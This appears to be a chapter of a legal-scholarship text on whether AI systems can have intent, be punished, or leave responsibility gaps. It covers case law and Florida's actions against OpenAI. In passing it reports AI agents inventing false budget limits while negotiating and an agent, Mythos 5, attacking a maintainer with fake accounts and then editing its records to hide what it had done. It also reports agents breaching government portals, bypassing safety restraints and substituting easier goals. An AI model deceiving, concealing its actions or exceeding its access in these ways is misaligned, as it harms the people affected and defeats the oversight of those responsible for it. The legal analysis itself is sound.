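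They can take that position because they separate three questions. *Status* is whether something is a legal person with rights and duties. *Attribution* is how the law assigns intent and responsibility for a particular purpose. *Governance* is how to manage risk and compensate victims in practice, through arrangements such as insurance and regulation. A court could attribute a negotiating program's false statements to the firm that used it without giving the program any legal status.

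Gervais and Nay argue that treating a program's conduct as intentional does not make the program a legal person. A legal person has a whole set of rights and duties, whereas attributing intent applies to one legal question at a time. The same conduct could count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution. Attribution also leaves a human being or a company responsible.

They propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional:

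- how much initiative the system takes without human control
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- whether anyone, including its designers, can explain what it did
- whether it operates somewhere risky, such as in health care or among children

Of the factors on the list, only initiative and persistence describe anything like an intention. If nobody can explain why a machine deleted a file, that is no evidence that it meant to. Opacity belongs on the list only if the aim is to decide who should bear the cost of a harm that nobody can explain. A judge who used the list to decide how much blame the machine deserved would be misusing it.

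### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as evidence of intention. In one, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while they introduced faults, including missing software, blocked file permissions and corrupted settings. They randomly varied the order and severity of the faults across 50 trials.

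The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other approaches, and in some trials it switched programming languages or wrote its own cryptographic code. It completed the task more often when all the kinds of fault were present than when the faults were mild, apparently because small fixes wouldn't work and it had to start again with a new design. It gave up in some trials, but it never replaced the assigned goal with another.

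Zero in 50 trials is less conclusive than it sounds. An agent with a 6 per cent chance of abandoning its goal for another in each independent trial could still do so in none of the 50.

Chance of seeing no case in 50 trials: 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045, or about 1 in 22

The result makes a rate much above 6 per cent unlikely, but it fits a rate of 2 or 3 per cent well. Agents on other tasks have replaced their assigned goals with easier ones, as some copies of Claude did during the translation of Bun.

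In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost low, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's agent had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the rounds allowed, and the contracts included terms that nobody had suggested. The agents also bluffed by opening with extreme offers and inventing budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

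Gervais and Nay state that their controlled tests covered only a few kinds of behaviour, don't represent all AI systems, and don't establish consciousness, moral agency or legal personhood. They also report that Claude Code designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. They take this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiments.

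Even taken at face value, the server experiment shows an agent pursuing a harmless goal that people had given it, while a prosecutor would have to show an intention to do the prohibited thing. The invented budget limits are closer to evidence of that intention, since many frauds involve a false statement made to gain an advantage. But they don't show what the agent would have done if it had expected the bluff to fail, or if the truth would have worked as well.

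### Convicting the system itself

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy went further than Gervais and Nay do. In a 2010 article that Abbott and Sarch discuss, he set out three models of criminal liability for what AI systems do:

- *Perpetration through another*: the system is an innocent agent, like the courier with the poisoned chocolates, and the person who used it to commit the crime is guilty.
- *Natural and probable consequence*: a programmer or user is guilty of an offence that they should have foreseen, either because they were careless or because they set the system to commit one crime and it committed another.
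- *Direct liability*: the system itself is guilty if it meets every requirement of the offence, both outward and mental.

Perpetration through another requires someone who intended the crime or knew that it would happen. Abbott and Sarch find the name of the second model odd, because the doctrine of natural and probable consequences normally applies to someone who has already helped with another person's crime. But they agree that ordinary rules on recklessness and negligence can deal with harm that people should have foreseen.

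Direct liability would matter most when no person is guilty. Suppose two expert programmers each write part of the software for a self-driving car. The two parts interact in a way that neither programmer could have foreseen, and the car deliberately steers into people wearing striped shirts. Abbott and Sarch call this a "Hard AI Crime". Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, use almost the same term for harm that no human planned or could foresee.

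To convict the car, a court would need a way to find a mental state in it. Abbott and Sarch suggest a test for purpose, based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends a result steers towards it, watches for signs of success or failure, and adjusts. If the car follows the pedestrian when he moves left, and would have followed him had he moved right, it has the purpose of hitting him in this sense.

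In a harder version of the case, the car might be trying to reduce the shadows on the road, because its training linked fewer shadows with good driving, and hitting pedestrians removes their shadows. Abbott and Sarch suspect that hitting them would still count as intentional, since a man who kills his aunt only to get his inheritance has killed her on purpose.

One account treats knowledge as a cluster of dispositions. A system knows a fact if it affirms the fact when asked, acts as though it were true, and changes its plans on learning that it is false. Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer shows how this test can give conflicting results. The model plainly had the purpose of getting its code accepted, because it created fake accounts when the maintainer resisted. It is harder to say whether it knew that it was attacking a real person. Once the researchers had clarified the facts,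 it usually said that an attack would be harmful but carried on anyway, so its answers are evidence that it knew and its plans are evidence that it didn't. A human defendant who gave those answers would have little chance of persuading a jury that he didn't know, because people's statements and plans usually draw on the same beliefs. Jurors would need evidence that this is also true of a model before reasoning about it in the same way.

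### The Random Darknet Shopper

The best-known case of police acting against a program involved a much simpler one, the Random Darknet Shopper. As part of an art project, it was given $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online black market, and the sellers sent its purchases to a Swiss gallery for display. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized the program's equipment and the purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. According to Abbott and Sarch, the prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to start a public debate.

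In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) use the case to compare crimes by people with similar acts by machines. A person who orders Ecstasy normally knows what it is and wants it. The Shopper bought things at random, so there is no reason to think it aimed to buy drugs. It performed the outward part of a crime without a guilty mind, even in the functional sense.

Lagioia and Sartor think that more sophisticated systems could meet the mental requirement too. In their view, people and machines, described abstractly enough, can both have the intentions, beliefs and awareness that criminal law requires. They imagine a medical robot that gives a patient a drug, causing a fatal allergic reaction. In one version, the robot had no record of the allergy. In the other, it knew about the allergy and gave the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to avoid expensive treatment.

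The difference would matter even if nobody blamed the robot, because the two robots need different repairs. Engineers could deal with the accident by giving the robot better information or letting it do less. The robot that killed on purpose already knew about the allergy, so they would have to change what it was willing to do. A finding of intent in this sense describes the system's disposition, which helps to predict what the system will do next.

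Lagioia and Sartor explain that before a court could convict an AI system, a legislature would have to impose legal duties on it. This would make the system a legal person in a limited sense, with duties but no rights. But some US states have moved in the opposite direction. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite laws in Idaho and Utah that deny legal personhood to AI.

Mukherjee and Chang would use evidence about a system's behaviour to find fault in people. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a team of other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can say that she only asked for a report. Under their proposal, the court would use the strength of the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight,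 and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then place these three features on a diagram of causes that links the system to its developers, the firms that adapted or deployed it, and its users.

Safety features are the most useful of the three, because people chose them or left them out. The system's goals are weaker evidence of anyone's intent. A planner may pursue speed relentlessly because its developer wanted that, or because training had an effect she never noticed. The court would still need her emails, test results and design documents to tell which.

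### What punishment needs

Abbott and Sarch ask whether punishing AI would do any good, whether it would violate principles, such as the one that punishment must be deserved, and whether something else would work better. The usual aims of punishment are retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and reform, and each requires something different of the offender.

*Retribution* means giving wrongdoers what they deserve, so it requires an offender who is culpable and can be made worse off. Abbott and Sarch think the law could construct a kind of culpability for machines. Criminal law condemns conduct that shows too little regard for other people's interests. A company shows too little regard if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on. An AI system might too, if its developers designed it to take account of people's interests and it then overrode those interests.

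It is harder to say how a machine could be worse off. Hart's definition of punishment, which Abbott and Sarch adopt, requires pain or something else "normally considered unpleasant". Because of the word "normally", the definition still covers unusual offenders such as the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, who wanted to go to prison. Abbott and Sarch also consider the philosopher Philippa Foot's view that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how it functions, a view that might extend to machines. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that only something with desires and at least rudimentary awareness has real interests.

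Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems have no such interests, and conclude that punishing one would not be unfair to it. That removes an objection to punishment, but it also removes the point of retribution, because a machine that can't be wronged can't be given what it deserves either. Evidence that a system could suffer would restore that point, but it would also mean that the system could be punished unjustly.

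*Deterrence* needs an offender or an audience that can recognise and respond to a threat. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a punishment deters others only if they see that their choices resemble those of whoever was punished. Abbott and Sarch doubted in 2019 that AI systems would respond to criminal penalties, though they thought a responsive system was possible in theory. An agent that did respond might do so by hiding what it had done. Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and a threat of deletion could give an agent a further reason to do the same.

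The threat of deletion might still influence developers and owners, because they would lose a system that earns them money. But the size of that loss has little to do with how much harm the system causes. Suppose a firm could prevent £200,000 of damage by spending £10,000 on a test, and the only penalty is to delete the agent. If the agent is worth less than £10,000 to the firm, the firm would save money by skipping the test.

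If the agent costs £500 to replace: the firm saves £10,000 − £500 = £9,500 by skipping the test

If the agent is unique and worth £50 million: the penalty is £50 million / £200,000 = 250 times the damage

An order to pay for the damage would give the firm a much better reason to run the test. Gervais and Nay add that AI agents can reappear in other forms, so punishing them afterward may have little effect. Deleting one copy of a program does its owner almost no harm if there is another copy on a different server.

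*Incapacitation* means stopping the offender from doing further harm. It requires only that the offender is dangerous and can be restrained. A company can switch an agent off, take away its passwords or disconnect it from the internet, and this works equally well whether the agent was malicious, mistaken or broken. These measures aren't punishment in Hart's sense, which requires a response to an offence. Waiting for a conviction would make the public less safe, since the agent might go on running while lawyers argued about what it knew. Some programs run on many computers that no single person controls, and these may be very hard to stop, but a guilty verdict wouldn't stop them either.

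*Reform* needs an offender who can change. A prison may teach a thief a trade or persuade him that stealing is wrong, but much of the change depends on him. Developers can change a model's dispositions directly by retraining it, which requires no conviction. Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios, though part of that improvement may reflect the newer model's greater suspicion that it was in a test. Better tests might settle that doubt, but a conviction would not. Lagioia and Sartor point out that the law could oblige people to disable or reprogram a harmful system while still applying criminal law only to humans.

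### What a conviction would add

A conviction can also express public condemnation, which an engineer's decision to retrain a model does not. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, find many open questions about the public's desire to punish AI. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan, whom Abbott and Sarch cite, argues that revenge on a robot may be necessary for its victims' psychological satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch reply that a popular punishment can still be unjust, and that giving in to a demand for revenge may encourage more such demands. They also consider convicting a system without punishing it. That would avoid the puzzle about unpleasantness, but the court would still be condemning something that may not understand condemnation.

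The best argument for punishing AI is that in hard cases nobody else is guilty. Abbott and Sarch think that looking closely enough to find some human error in every such case would make criminal law intolerably intrusive, because the police would have to treat every lapse of attention in a programming team as a possible crime. They are right, but it doesn't follow that courts should punish the machine instead. Sometimes a death is nobody's crime, as when an unforeseeable accident contaminates a box of chocolates.

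Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that the drawbacks are too great when smaller changes to the law on people's liability could achieve nearly as much. Their greatest worry is "rights creep", in which an AI system could begin as a legal person with duties and no rights, then acquire rights later, as American companies did when the Supreme Court extended their protections for political speech and religious belief. Criminal defendants already have more procedural protection than almost anyone else in court. If an AI system gained even the right to a hearing and an appeal, its owner could use them to keep a dangerous system running longer.

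## Who answers for the harm when the machine cannot?

If courts can't usefully convict an AI system, the people it harms have to turn to whoever built, sold or used it. The builders, sellers and users may honestly say that they didn't want or foresee the harm. A *responsibility gap* is a case in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

### The responsibility gap

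The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. His argument was roughly this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do once it has adapted to its surroundings.
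3. It is therefore unfair to hold its makers or users responsible for what it does after that.

For example, a warehouse robot might learn that cutting across a walkway saves nine seconds, and then hit a worker there. The programmer never told the robot to use the walkway, and the manager didn't know it had started to. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

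The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. But the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't order this attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, whom officers can't fully control and whom we don't fully blame.

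Matthias's second premise is often true of single actions but false of rates. An airline can't predict whose suitcase it will lose on Friday, but it knows roughly how many it will lose this year. Similarly, the owner of an office agent may know roughly how often it does something harmful, even though he can't predict which task will go wrong. Recklessness and negligence are about risks, so he can be guilty of either without being able to predict any particular accident. The same is true of an officer who launches an aircraft knowing that it often fails to recognise a surrender.

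A gap in responsibility remains when nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, as in Abbott and Sarch's example of a car that steers into people in striped shirts. But people can't use the same surprise as an excuse for long. Before June 2026, an AI company might have said that nobody would expect an agent researching medical spending to break into a government server, but no company can say that now that an agent has breached the Medicare portal.

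Two other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible and can adapt to new technology as it has to other changes. Peter Königs (2022) asks defenders of the gap to say more clearly when it occurs and why it would matter. He rejects the two worries he finds most important, that gaps have bad consequences and that they make a just war impossible.

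Königs is more convincing about the warehouse than about the war. Strict liability can make the warehouse's owner pay the injured worker, much as it makes a tiger's keeper pay. A war crimes trial is mainly meant to condemn someone, and no payment can do that. But it would be unjust to pick an officer to blame just so that someone is held responsible.

### Risky agents without intentions

Lawyers face a more practical version of the problem, because many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way round it. Their argument runs as follows:

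1. In areas such as free speech, copyright and crime, liability often depends on a person's intention or other state of mind.
2. Current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do.
3. If courts kept looking for an intention, people might escape liability by having a program do the work.
4. The law already has ways to deal with actors whose intentions are hidden or missing.
5. Courts should use these for AI programs, and should make the people and companies behind the programs answer for the results.

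The third step could happen in copyright cases, for example. In the United States, someone who infringes copyright wilfully may owe up to $150,000 for each work. A program can't infringe wilfully if it has no will, so a company might argue that it owes less because a program did the copying.

The fourth step covers two methods. The first is to *ascribe* an intention, which means treating someone as though he had it whether or not he did. If a man throws a brick into a crowd knowing it will almost certainly hit someone, a civil court will treat him as though he wanted to hit someone. The second is to apply an *objective standard*, which compares a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and ignores what he was thinking. A driver who steers with his knees is negligent even if he sincerely believes he can do it safely.

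Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the programs to an objective standard wherever the law would require a guilty state of mind from a human actor. Where the law is already stricter, they would leave it unchanged.

| What the law requires before a human actor is liable | What it would require when an AI program does the same thing |
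|---|---|
| Purpose, knowledge or recklessness | A failure of reasonable care by the people behind the program |
| Negligence | The same |
| A breach of the highest duty of care, such as a trustee owes | The same |
| No fault (strict liability) | The same |

The people behind a program could be liable in several ways. A firm that uses a program to make contracts would be bound by them, even if nobody there knew their terms. A firm could be liable for training or supervising its program badly, as it could for an employee. A company that hosts a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Ayres and Balkin don't want anyone to owe less care just because a machine has replaced a person. A bank that replaces a financial adviser with a chatbot would therefore owe its clients as much care as before.

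This proposal doesn't depend on any theory of machine understanding, or even on the second premise being true. If AI programs turned out to have intentions, a court could still ask whether the company had tested its program properly.

### Liberty and invented crimes

To justify dropping the law's usual concern with states of mind, Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for that concern is to protect human freedom. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Otherwise, a journalist with good evidence that a senator took bribes might stay silent for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to require prosecutors in threat cases to show that the defendant had some awareness that his words were threatening.

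A computer program has no political freedom to lose, and it doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit. So Ayres and Balkin think the reason for looking at a speaker's state of mind doesn't apply when the speaker is a program.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is a false accusation. Someone asks a language model to list all the crimes a certain man has committed, and it lists crimes that never happened, with dates. It makes no sense to ask whether the model lied. They compare it to a badly designed product. They think it is wrong to compare it to a careless journalist, because journalists are supposed to check their sources before publishing, while the models Ayres and Balkin describe just generate text on request.

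The designers would then have to take reasonable care in choosing the training text, filtering harmful output, testing the model and updating it when problems appear. They would have to warn users if the model was especially likely to defame people, but a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. If one company trained the base model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its part in the work.

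The user keeps more of the traditional protection because she is a person with intentions. If she publishes the list, ordinary defamation law applies to her, with some changes. If she designed her prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, Ayres and Balkin would treat the prompt as proof of the guilty state of mind the law requires. They also think users should check a model's output as long as models often fabricate information.

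They cite the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told someone that he had been accused of financial misconduct. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Among other things, she found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, since it had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. Walters would probably have lost under Ayres and Balkin's standard too, because it also depends on how careful the company was.

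### Lowering the fault required of people

The proposal's argument about liberty doesn't fully address one problem. Although a program has no freedom to protect, the people who would pay the damages do. Under the proposal, a columnist who wrote a false sentence about a senator would be liable only if she knew it was false or was reckless about it. A company whose model produced the same sentence, with the same damage to the senator, would be liable even if it had only been careless.

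Companies may also respond by making their models too cautious. If a model refused every question about politicians' criminal records, voters would lose true answers as well as false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious liar just because some people want to hear him. They are right about malicious lies, but their reply doesn't settle what to do about honest mistakes. American law protects many honest mistakes about public figures so that people can hear more of the truth.

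This objection is more serious when the penalty is prison than when it is damages. A company that only has to pay for damage it could reasonably have prevented has little to complain about, because the makers of ladders and kettles already live with that rule. In criminal law, though, the Model Penal Code treats the courier who suspected poison much more severely than the one who carelessly ignored his warnings, and if a standard of reasonable care always replaced recklessness, an engineer could lose the benefit of that distinction. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law among the areas that depend on intention, but their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, mainly concern civil claims, where their proposal is much easier to accept.

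### California's rule against blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which came into force in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada, which suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, would have had trouble making that argument under the California law.

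The law is narrower than it may sound. It doesn't create strict liability, and the person suing still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. It also expressly allows defendants to present other defences, including evidence that:

- the system didn't cause the harm
- nobody could have foreseen it
- some other person or organisation was partly or wholly at fault

If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, its owner can't escape blame by saying that the agent decided to do it. The owner can argue that the customer's own employee deleted them, that the developer sold him an agent with a hidden fault, or that no reasonable person would have expected an agent with those permissions to delete anything.

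That last defence is Matthias's argument in legal form. California no longer lets defendants cite a machine's autonomy, but they can still cite its unpredictability, and autonomous machines are often unpredictable. The distinction is still sensible, because what an owner could have foreseen is evidence of whether he was careful, and the machine's autonomy is not. An owner who let an agent delete files after reading that other agents had deleted the wrong ones would have a weak defence.

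### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts usually apply product liability to physical things such as cars and toasters. The victim can then often win by showing that the design was defective, without identifying a careless employee. A chatbot company would therefore prefer a court to treat the chatbot's output as a service or as speech.

A federal court in Florida considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that his conversations with a personalised chatbot had contributed to his death. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that one journalist called the resulting opinion AI's "Big Tobacco Moment".

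In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about ideas it expressed, which would include a chatbot's opinion about death. The company had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge wasn't prepared to accept this at that stage, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech.

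A company can weaken its own free speech defense by saying that its chatbot understands nothing. If nobody means anything by the chatbot's words, it is harder to argue that a court would be silencing a speaker. The company could still reply that its programmers are the speakers, or that users have a right to receive the words, so the point doesn't settle the free speech question.

The judge decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided those questions and no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

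### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under a 1985 directive.

Under the new rules, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Because she may know very little about how an AI system works, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the case is still too technically complex for her to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, the court can presume what she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

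Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. The maker of the warehouse robot could therefore be liable for selling a robot that was able to teach itself a dangerous route, even though it hadn't learned that route when it was sold. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their updates, or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

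Some victims would still get nothing, so a version of the responsibility gap remains even when liability doesn't require fault. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover damage to a person's reputation, so it wouldn't help the man whom a chatbot falsely accused of crimes. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict it.

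A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims with claims that do depend on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what its AI system did, a court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and the system's behavior. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules now depend on each country's ordinary law.

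### Florida's criminal investigation

These rules all concern compensation, but Florida's attorney general has gone further by investigating whether an AI company committed a crime. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and later read his conversations with ChatGPT. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that he had asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention.

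In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

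This remark covers only half of the crime, because under Florida's standard jury instructions an accomplice must also have consciously intended the crime to happen. A porter who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest has, in a sense, helped him if he later turns up with a gun, but she is guilty only if she meant to help him attack people. To know whether ChatGPT would be a murderer if it were a person, we would have to know what that person was thinking. The same answers could come from an accomplice or from someone as innocent as the courier with the poisoned chocolates.

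It is more suspicious to give those answers to someone who also asks how many victims he needs, and a jury might infer a great deal from it if the porter had heard every question. But the chatbot's words alone can't prove what OpenAI intended. Prosecutors would ordinarily need evidence of what people at the company knew or wanted. Their demands for documents fit this need, covering OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence and on reporting crimes to the police, charts of its managers, and a list of employees who work on ChatGPT.

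Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier accepted that charging a company over what a language model did would be "uncharted territory". OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman told Schneider, in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (2026), that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. The case was also politically useful to Uthmeier, who was running for election that November.

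### The state's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026 Florida also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceiving the public about how safe and reliable ChatGPT is, and calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community in general. The state also alleges negligence and failure to warn, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

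The complaint alleges several degrees of fault. It describes a "careless" launch, but it also says the defendants knew that ChatGPT was dangerous, and it accuses Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct". All of these accusations are about people and companies, so Florida could win even if OpenAI proved that ChatGPT didn't understand its conversations with Ikner.

Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September because the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims.

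On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI while the case continues. Walker and Lotz describe this as a request to halt ChatGPT's development. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints, including when they breached the Australian portal and accessed Hugging Face. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, not just one company.

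An injunction suits this evidence better than a murder charge. A judge deciding whether to grant one mainly aims to prevent future harm, so she can consider what the agents are likely to do without deciding whether they, or anyone at OpenAI, had a guilty mind. She would still need evidence connecting the incidents to the people of Florida. An internal agent's attack on a server in Australia is weak evidence about what the public version of ChatGPT will say to a teenager in Miami.

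### A crime without a stated mental element

Earlier that month, on 8 September, Uthmeier had proposed a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. "A chatbot cannot be charged," he said, but the corporation behind it can. The proposal would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with practical control over its design, training or safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, supervision by a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in the state.

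The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office released no full text of the proposal and didn't specify what level of knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove to convict a company. Perry says nobody had drafted the bill. Florida's legislature can't consider one before March 2027 unless it holds a special session.

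Uthmeier's own remarks suggest different answers. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that the law would focus on the "actions and words" of AI systems, which suggests that a company could be guilty because of what its chatbot said. But when Uthmeier described the existing investigation, he asked what designs executives had chosen, what they intended and how much they knew.

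The choice would make a large difference. Suppose a chatbot explains how to pick a lock to a man who says he has lost his keys, and he uses the advice to burgle a house.

| What prosecutors would have to prove | Would the company be guilty? |
|---|---|
| Only that the chatbot helped with a crime | Yes, however careful the company was |
| That the company was negligent | Only if it fell well short of the precautions a reasonable company would take |
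| That the company was reckless | Only if its people knew of a serious, unjustified risk and ignored it |
| That the company intended to help | No, unless someone there wanted burglars to succeed |

An offence with no mental element would be hard to justify. In *Morissette*, the U.S. Supreme Court associated liability without a guilty mind with small penalties and little disgrace, but a conviction for helping with a murder would bring a heavy penalty and great disgrace. The offence would also disregard any care a company had taken, which was Dickson's objection to absolute liability in Canada. Requiring intent would make the offence almost useless, since AI companies very rarely intend their customers to commit murder. Recklessness is a more promising standard because it would cover executives who read warnings about violent users and did nothing, but not a company that had taken reasonable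 precautions and was deceived.

Uthmeier conceded that nobody can imprison a company. That only slightly weakens Hart's objection to punishing the blameless, because employees could still lose their jobs and Floridians could lose a service if a court suspended the business.

### The lawsuits over the shooting

The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the men who died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May. The Star's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026) reports that the suit calls ChatGPT a co-conspirator. But the legal claims are that OpenAI designed a defective product and failed to warn the public, and neither claim depends on ChatGPT being able to conspire. The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), filed by another plaintiff in July, opens with Uthmeier's remark about murder charges and then also describes ChatGPT as a product.

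OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The families say the conversations should have set off an alarm.

A dangerous conversation is easier to notice after a shooting than beforehand, among millions of others. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, and in ten of them someone is planning an attack. An automatic monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

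Correct alarms: 9

False alarms: about 100 million / 10,000 = 10,000

Share of alarms that are correct: 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09 per cent, or about 1 in 1,100

The police couldn't investigate 10,000 people a day to find nine. But the company could have its own staff read the flagged conversations first. At five minutes each, that would take about 100 people working eight hours a day, which a large AI company can afford. The loss of privacy is harder to dismiss, since strangers would read what thousands of innocent people had written. A court would weigh these kinds of burdens and benefits in deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plan would not be a complete defense if a reasonable company would have found out.

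In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises two of its arguments, that AI chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one. A widow suing the company had already argued that free speech can't protect OpenAI from her claim.

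The argument about factual information is strong when a chatbot answers one innocent question. People can also learn from libraries and search engines when a building is busy, and holding these services liable for every criminal who uses them would make ordinary information hard to get. The argument is weaker if the complaint is about the whole series of questions. Unlike a library book, software can be designed to detect that the same person has also asked how many victims he needs, so the lack of such a safeguard may be a design fault even if every answer was true.

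The judge in *Garcia* rejected the argument that an app isn't a product when the claims concerned defects in its design, but that ruling doesn't bind other judges. If a judge accepts the argument for ChatGPT this time, the families will have to show that people at OpenAI were careless and owed a duty to strangers on a university campus.

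## Whom do ordinary people blame when an AI system does harm?

If the Florida families' suits go to trial, jurors may have to decide how much of the fault belongs to OpenAI. They can't hold ChatGPT liable, because it isn't a legal person, but they may still blame it. That could affect how much they blame OpenAI and anyone else involved.

### The Path Model of Blame

In 2014 the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed the Path Model of Blame, in which people decide on blame by asking a sequence of questions. They first ask whether a person caused the harm and, if so, whether he meant to. If he meant to, they ask what his reasons were. If he didn't, they ask whether he had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether he could have prevented it.

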